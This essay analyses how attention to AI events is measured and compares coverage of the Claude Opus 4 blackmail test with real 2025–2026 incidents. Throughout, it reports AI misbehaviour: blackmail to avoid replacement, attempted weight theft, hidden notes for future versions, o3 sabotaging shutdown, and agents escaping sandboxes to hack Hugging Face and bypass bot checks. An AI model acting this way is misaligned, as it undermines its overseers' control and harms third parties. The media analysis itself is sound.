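A single attention score could combine news, searches, posts and legislative mentions. Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research papers, calculates a similar score. The University of Adelaide's *Attention Score* lists the default weights as 8 points for a news story, 5 for a blog post, 3 for a policy document and 1 for a tweet.

Davis (2021), in *Unpacking The Altmetric Black Box*, examined a change that the newsletter writer Kent Anderson had spotted on Altmetric's help page, which now listed a tweet as worth 0.25 points instead of 1. For one *Nature* paper, Davis calculated a score of 3,000 with the old weight and 1,601 with the new one. Altmetric displayed a score of 2,540, which he couldn't reproduce with either weight. Altmetric replied that only its explanation had changed, and that a tweet's weight had always varied from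 0.25 to just over 1, depending partly on how often the account had shared the same paper.

The same change could reverse the order of two AI events. Here is an invented example:

| | Laboratory result | Real incident |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | 100 | 200 |
| Tweets | 2,000 | 600 |
| Policy documents | 0 | 10 |
| Score with 1 point per tweet | 2,800 | 2,230 |
| Score with 0.25 points per tweet | 1,300 | 1,780 |

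These weights are as arbitrary as any that could be assigned to legislators' remarks and inquiries. For instance, ten policy documents add less to the score than four news stories.

Altmetric's chief operating officer told Davis that the score is meant to help users see where there is activity to explore, and that they should always look at the underlying mentions. That is a fair defence of a tool for finding papers, but a score is much less useful for deciding which type of event draws more attention. If one type leads on all four measures, it also leads on any weighted sum with positive weights, so the score adds nothing. If the measures disagree, which type leads can depend on the weights chosen.

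It is better to give each matched pair a row in a table, with separate ratios for news volume, search interest, spread and legislative mentions. Readers can then see whether, for example, laboratory results get more news coverage while real incidents get more legislative mentions.

Testing four measures separately raises the risk of a false alarm. If the measures were independent and there were no real differences, the chance that at least one test would give p < 0.05 could be as high as 19%. The researcher can name one main measure in advance, or lower the threshold to 0.0125 for each of the four. At that threshold, the sign test can reach significance only with at least eight pairs, and with exactly eight, all must differ in the same direction.

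## The blackmail test compared with real incidents

The blackmail test is the best-known example of an AI event that drew attention without causing real harm. Comparing it properly with the real incidents of 2025 would require an article count, a search figure, a view count and a list of legislative mentions for each event. Hardly any of this data exists, apart from some of the legislative mentions.

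### The published figures

For several events, the only available measure is the number of reports in each event's AI Incident Database (AIID) record. The AIID's page on Anthropic lists this number for the two cases in which people misused Claude, and its *SaaStr* page lists it for the Replit deletion, in which SaaStr lost its data. The number for Grok's antisemitic posts appears beside USA Today's *'MechaHitler'* (2025), an article in the record of that incident.

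| Event | Type | Reports in the AIID | News articles | Views | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test | Laboratory result | 1, with no incident record | None found | 3.7 million for one copy of the February 2026 clip, undated (Green) | None found |
| Misuse of Claude, April 2025 | Real incident | 5 | None found | None found | None found |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Real incident | 34 | None found | None found | A record for "AI risk", during a plateau that began a month earlier |
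| Replit deletion, July 2025 | Real incident | 5 | None found | None found | None found |
| Espionage with Claude Code, November 2025 | Real incident | 34 | None found | None found | None found |

This table can't replace a head-to-head count, which still doesn't seem to exist. The AI Incident Database (AIID) indexes harms and near harms "realized in the real world", so the blackmail test has no incident record, and contributors had little reason to collect articles about it. The 34 to 1 difference in the AIID column is therefore a poor measure of relative coverage. The single report on the test is the HuffPost article, but at least seven other outlets covered the same story.

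The AIID's numbers are also a poor guide to which real incidents got more coverage. Anthropic disclosed both misuse cases, yet the espionage record has 34 reports and the April record has five. Journalists may well have been more interested in Chinese state hackers than in social media bots, but contributors may also have kept adding articles to one record and stopped early on the other. The numbers do give some idea of timing. In the AIID's timeline for the Grok posts, 20 of the 34 reports fall on one date and 31 on just three, which suggests a short burst of coverage.

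The OECD's monitor lists articles under each entry without giving a total, and an entry can cover more than one event. Its entry on the blackmail test, dated 27 May 2025, also covers the experiment on OpenAI's o3. *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) is dated 6 July, but USA Today reports that users saw the antisemitic posts on 8 July, so the entry probably includes earlier complaints about political bias. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) covers a single event, so counting its articles by hand would be a reasonable start.

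### The case that the laboratory result won

Anthropic released the Claude 4 system card on Thursday 22 May 2025. Semafor had published a story by 7:42 the next morning, and Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, covered it for Fortune less than four hours later. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* includes answers Anthropic executives gave the outlet at the company's developer conference on launch day. The Israeli outlet Ynetnews also covered the test, as did Shein (2025), in *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, for the trade publication eWeek on 26 May. A month after the launch, Willison called the heavy media attention unsurprising.

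Many real incidents get much less attention. Atherton's roundup of April and May 2025 lists more than eighty new AIID records, many of them each describing a single fraud. In one, a scammer reportedly used an AI-generated voice to get $2,000 from a mother in Colorado. In his roundup of May to July 2026, Atherton describes searching for incidents in Kosovo that had received little or no attention from media outside the country. The blackmail test almost certainly got more coverage than most of these cases. A laboratory result can therefore draw more attention than a real incident, although these examples don't show which type usually draws more.

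The story returned to the news again in May 2026, three months after the video clip, when Anthropic posted its explanation for the behaviour on X. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026) reported that Elon Musk had replied "So it was Yud's fault?", a joke about Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings, then added "Maybe me too." Thubron assumed his readers might remember the original story but retold it anyway, calling the target of the threat a fictional executive in one paragraph and an engineer in the next. He also gave a blackmail rate of up to 96%, a figure from the later study of 16 models.

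However, Anthropic supplied the material for much of this renewed coverage. It published the June 2025 study, its UK policy chief made the remarks in the clip, and it released the explanation in May 2026. Jason Lemkin, whose database Replit's agent deleted, had no research team to publish new findings about the deletion every few months. How long an event stays in the news depends partly on how often someone with a large audience brings it up again.

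A fixed list of outlets would allow a fairer comparison. Fortune (2025) covered the Replit deletion on 23 July, five days after the AIID's date for the incident, and had published at least two pieces on the blackmail test within five days of its disclosure. Two pieces against one at a single outlet is too little evidence for a conclusion. Searching fifty outlets in the same way, over equal time windows, would show whether newsrooms that knew about both events gave one more space.

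### The case against

The blackmail test was one of many laboratory results, most of which probably drew little notice, though nobody has counted. The same system card contained other alarming findings. According to Axios, the testing firm Apollo Research found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future versions of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo recommended against releasing that version, even within Anthropic. In another test, the model tried to steal a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when it was led to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it.

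These findings would make a good comparison because the company, date and document are the same. A researcher could collect every article about the system card and record which findings appear in the headline, in the text or not at all. The articles cited above can't serve this purpose because they are known for covering the blackmail. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) also quotes headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had the "ability to deceive", so the blackmail didn't get all the attention.

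Another finding may have been more prominent on social media. Goldman describes a backlash against the model's "ratting behavior" in a test where it reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities. The blackmail might therefore rank as the system card's biggest story by news volume but behind the whistleblowing by number of posts.

The launch of a major product also helped draw attention to the blackmail test. Axios opened with the new model's coding skills and its safety rating before describing the blackmail scenario. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* also discusses the safety rating at length.

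Test results could also get coverage without a launch. On the weekend after the launch, the research firm Palisade posted on X that o3 had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. This result came from an outside group, yet it reached the news and the OECD's monitor. The blackmail story may have helped by making reporters look for similar results. The June study of 16 models also got coverage without a launch, but by then the press was already familiar with the blackmail story.

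Several real harms in 2025 also drew heavy coverage, including Grok's antisemitic posts and deaths that relatives linked to chatbots. It is not known whether any of them drew more coverage than the blackmail test.

### What the headlines left out

If readers thought Claude had threatened a real engineer, some of the attention went to an incident that never happened. Eight articles give a rough idea of how the press presented the test. One of them, *AI Model Threatens Blackmail Over Affair in Company Safety Test*, appeared on the Canadian site The Deep Dive after the June study.

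| Outlet | Wording in the headline | Where the article first mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor | "resorts to blackmail in simulations" | Headline |
| The Deep Dive | "in Company Safety Test" | Headline |
| Fortune | "threatened to reveal engineer's affair" | Summary above the text |
| Ynetnews | "tried to blackmail its creators" | Subheading |
| HuffPost | "Would Try To Blackmail Engineers" | First sentence |
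| eWeek | "Threatens Blackmail" | First sentence |
| The Decoder | "blackmailed an engineer" | First sentence |
| Axios | "shows ability to deceive and blackmail" | Below the launch news |

Only two of the eight headlines clearly indicate a test. Many people would miss the hint in HuffPost's "would", and The Decoder's headline could be about a crime. All eight articles mention testing, most of them right away. A careful reader would have understood that it was a test, but someone who saw only the headline might not have.

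These eight articles aren't a random sample. Even if they were, two out of eight would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 59%. A proper study would take every distinct article from the first two weeks and have two people code the headline and the text separately. It would also need a survey, because counting headlines doesn't measure what people believed.

### Why the story travelled so far

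The story of the blackmail test is easy to retell. An AI learns that an engineer is about to replace it, finds out about his affair and threatens to expose him. People can follow this without knowing how a language model works, but explaining why a model would copy its weights to another server requires a paragraph of background. Thubron's inconsistent details are minor evidence for this explanation, because a story with a strong plot can still circulate after people lose track of the exact facts.

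The blackmail test also fits a familiar film theme, the machine that resists being switched off. That theme can't fully explain the test's fame, because the self-propagating worms and hidden notes fit it too and don't seem to have become nearly as famous. The affair sets the blackmail apart from them. If the affair helped draw attention, then among tests in which a model resists its makers, those with a human secret or a personal threat should draw more coverage. Coverage of the June 2025 study, which simulated blackmail and killing, is one way to check this.

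Anthropic's disclosure also made the story easier to report. Reporters had an official document to quote, nobody disputed that the events in the test had happened, and a company is more credible than a rival when it describes its own product's misbehaviour. But Anthropic also disclosed the worms, the attempted theft of weights and the April 2025 misuse cases, so disclosure probably made wide coverage possible without determining which finding received it.

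The plot is therefore the most plausible reason this finding stood out from the rest of the document. The launch and the disclosure could explain why the document itself got so much attention, but separating their effects would require comparing several launches and several kinds of disclosure.

### The marketing charge and the reply

Some critics think Anthropic wanted the attention. David Sacks accused its researchers of reworking their prompt to get a headline, and a member of the company's alignment-science team said the exercise was meant to produce visceral results for policymakers. This supports the critics' claim, but wanting to influence policymakers is a different motive from wanting to sell a product.

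Some evidence suggests that the publicity hurt the product. Goldman reports that some people on social media thought the test results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. At the developer conference, Anthropic executives acknowledged the behaviours after Axios pressed them, whereas companies usually promote their best marketing material without being pressed. Neither point proves what Anthropic intended, since a company can misjudge how people will respond.

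Goldman replies to the critics that Anthropic deserves credit for its openness and that other companies should follow its example. She worries that a backlash will lead them to publish less. When she wrote, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. She also criticises the coverage, because headlines about an evil AI can leave people wondering whether every chatbot is plotting against them.

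Her argument also matters for counting. If companies respond to bad publicity by publishing fewer test results, total attention to laboratory results falls even if each published result is as newsworthy as before. If alarming results bring free publicity, however, companies have a reason to publish more of them. The researcher should therefore report how many results each company published, alongside the attention per result.

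The Hugging Face attack drew the same accusation, although it had a real victim. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, Box's chief information security officer, said both companies came out of the attack looking too good.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that the attack was not a stunt, since OpenAI lost control of its models, took days to notice and ended up with law enforcement involved. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, concedes that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that this would outweigh the damage of having models it can't control.

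He had also posted on Bluesky about reports that OpenAI's models had left notes to help later versions escape. People replied that the attack was marketing, that software has no intentions of its own, and that the models were only repeating hacker stories from their training data. Critics and defenders of the blackmail test had already argued over very similar points. The replies to one columnist can't show what the public thought, but they suggest that people still raise the objections they make to laboratory results when the damage is real.

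### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 study of emotion-like states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a natural comparison with the break-ins, but no article count is available for it or for the blackmail test. According to the OECD's entry on the study, these states influenced the model's behaviour and could lead it to blackmail, deceive or cheat in simulations that put it under pressure.

The April study is useful because it repeats the best-known part of the 2025 story. If blackmail alone made a test famous, the study should have drawn similar coverage. It doesn't seem to have, but that is only an impression. If a count confirmed it, the likely reasons would be that blackmail by a Claude model was no longer new and that the study didn't accompany a major launch.

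The Hugging Face attack and the break-ins disclosed after it appear to have drawn much more coverage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* includes articles from the Guardian, The Atlantic, Reuters, Wired, the Washington Post and the New York Times. At least seven entries in the OECD's monitor concern the attack or stories that grew out of it. Because of the monitor's four-day limit, a story that returns to the news repeatedly gets more entries than one with the same number of articles published all at once. The seven entries are therefore evidence that the story lasted, but only weak evidence of how much coverage it received.

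Report counts in the AI Incident Database (AIID) don't reliably reflect how much news coverage these cases received. The break-in by Anthropic's internal research model has 16 reports and the Hugging Face attack has 12, even though the break-in was not the bigger story in the news that summer. The Hugging Face attack has about a third as many reports as Grok's antisemitic posts, and four of its 12 aren't news articles. Two are statements by OpenAI, one is a statement by Hugging Face, and one is a technical reconstruction by outside researchers. The two other breaches that Anthropic announced on the same day as the break-in have only four reports each, but articles that cover all three breaches may be filed under just one of them.

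Most headlines about the attack also left out the test. Straight Arrow quotes two, from CNBC and ABC7, and the AIID's record has eight more news articles. Of these ten headlines, only CNBC's mentions a training environment, although the Washington Post's refers to models "breaking out of their cages". Most of the others describe rogue AI or a hack. People who saw only the headlines would have had trouble telling that the blackmail was simulated or that the Hugging Face attack began in a test, so the difference between a laboratory result and a real incident can't explain which story they clicked on. Editors knew the difference, so it could still have influenced how much space they gave each story.

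### New facts brought new coverage

From 16 to 20 July, the public did not know whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the AIID's record for those days contains only Hugging Face's disclosure. All eight news articles in the record appeared after OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own.

This check, proposed earlier to separate the harm from the test, suggests that large outlets had limited interest in a break-in by unknown agents. Coverage grew once the story involved a famous company that had lost control of its models. The evidence is thin, because the editors may have gathered the articles after 21 July and left out earlier ones. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the earliest of the seven entries, is also dated 21 July.

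Coverage picked up again a week later, when Reuters and Wired reported on 28 July that the agents had compromised a customer of Modal Labs and other third-party accounts. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) followed on 31 July. Its AI-generated summary describes breaches at two other companies, then claims that no agents left OpenAI's network. This is a good reason to read the articles before assigning them to an event. Anthropic had announced its three breaches on 30 July.

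In August, coverage widened from one attack to a series. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, published on 5 August, covered a new case of AI models creating fake identities and trying to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* groups together escapes by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. Nisha (2026), in *The Month in Cyber*, reported that OpenAI researchers gave a talk about the Hugging Face attack at the Black Hat security conference and called it a "watershed moment for computer security as an industry".

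The OECD added an entry on 19 August about OpenAI's two-week pause in developing and testing its most advanced models. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), added four days later, covers an investigation by the state of Alabama. OpenAI and METR published their reports on the attack at the end of the month, which gave journalists many more details to write about.

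Coverage continued after the August reports. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) is dated 6 September and describes agents posting more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site. On 25 September the New York Times covered another technical reconstruction of the attack, which showed that an agent had tried to use a second AI model to get past a test meant to block bots.

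Each wave followed a new fact or an official action. Attention to the blackmail test was closer to repeated interest in the same facts. The February clip and the May 2026 coverage concerned threats that Anthropic had described in 2025, although the May coverage added an explanation. An attack on real systems can lead to further news for months, from logs, victims and investigators. A finished experiment usually produces more news only if someone discusses it again or runs another.

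Comparing the two cases only over the 14-day window proposed earlier would understate the total coverage of the attack. Counted from 16 July, that window ends on 29 July, so it includes OpenAI's admission and the news about Modal but nothing from August. For the blackmail test, the 14 days from 22 May probably contain most of the original burst. The proposed 90-day window would include the August reports on the attack.

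### How the coding changes the result for 2026

The OECD's monitor counts escapes that reach outside systems as incidents. According to the explanation attached to its August entry on the four developers' models, unauthorised access and attempts to cause harm are enough, even if some of the attacks did no damage. On that reasoning, the Hugging Face attack is a real incident rather than a mixed case.

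Which type seems to have drawn the most attention in 2026 depends on the choice. No article counts exist, so the table below is a judgement based on the coverage described above.

| Treatment of the Hugging Face attack | Type that probably drew the most coverage in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Real incident | Real incidents |
| Mixed case | Mixed cases, with the order of the other two types unknown |
| Left out with the other mixed cases | Unknown |
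| Laboratory result | Laboratory results |

Leaving out the mixed cases removes most of the year's biggest stories about AI agents. The remaining real incidents include the PocketOS deletion and the attack on a Matplotlib maintainer, and the laboratory results include the April study. There is no good evidence about which group drew more attention. Coding the Hugging Face attack as a real incident gives a clear answer, but one that depends on a single event. The AIID lists no news articles about the attack from before 21 July, which suggests that it became news partly because it originated in a test at OpenAI.

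Average report counts in the AIID don't reliably show how newsworthy real incidents are. The four real incidents of 2025 in the first table average 19.5 reports each. Adding the Hugging Face attack lowers the average to 18, and adding Anthropic's three breaches and the sandbox escape by Claude Mythos Preview, which has three reports, lowers it to 13. These are some of the most prominent AI stories of 2026, yet adding them makes real incidents look less newsworthy, because contributors happened to file more articles about Grok and the espionage campaign.
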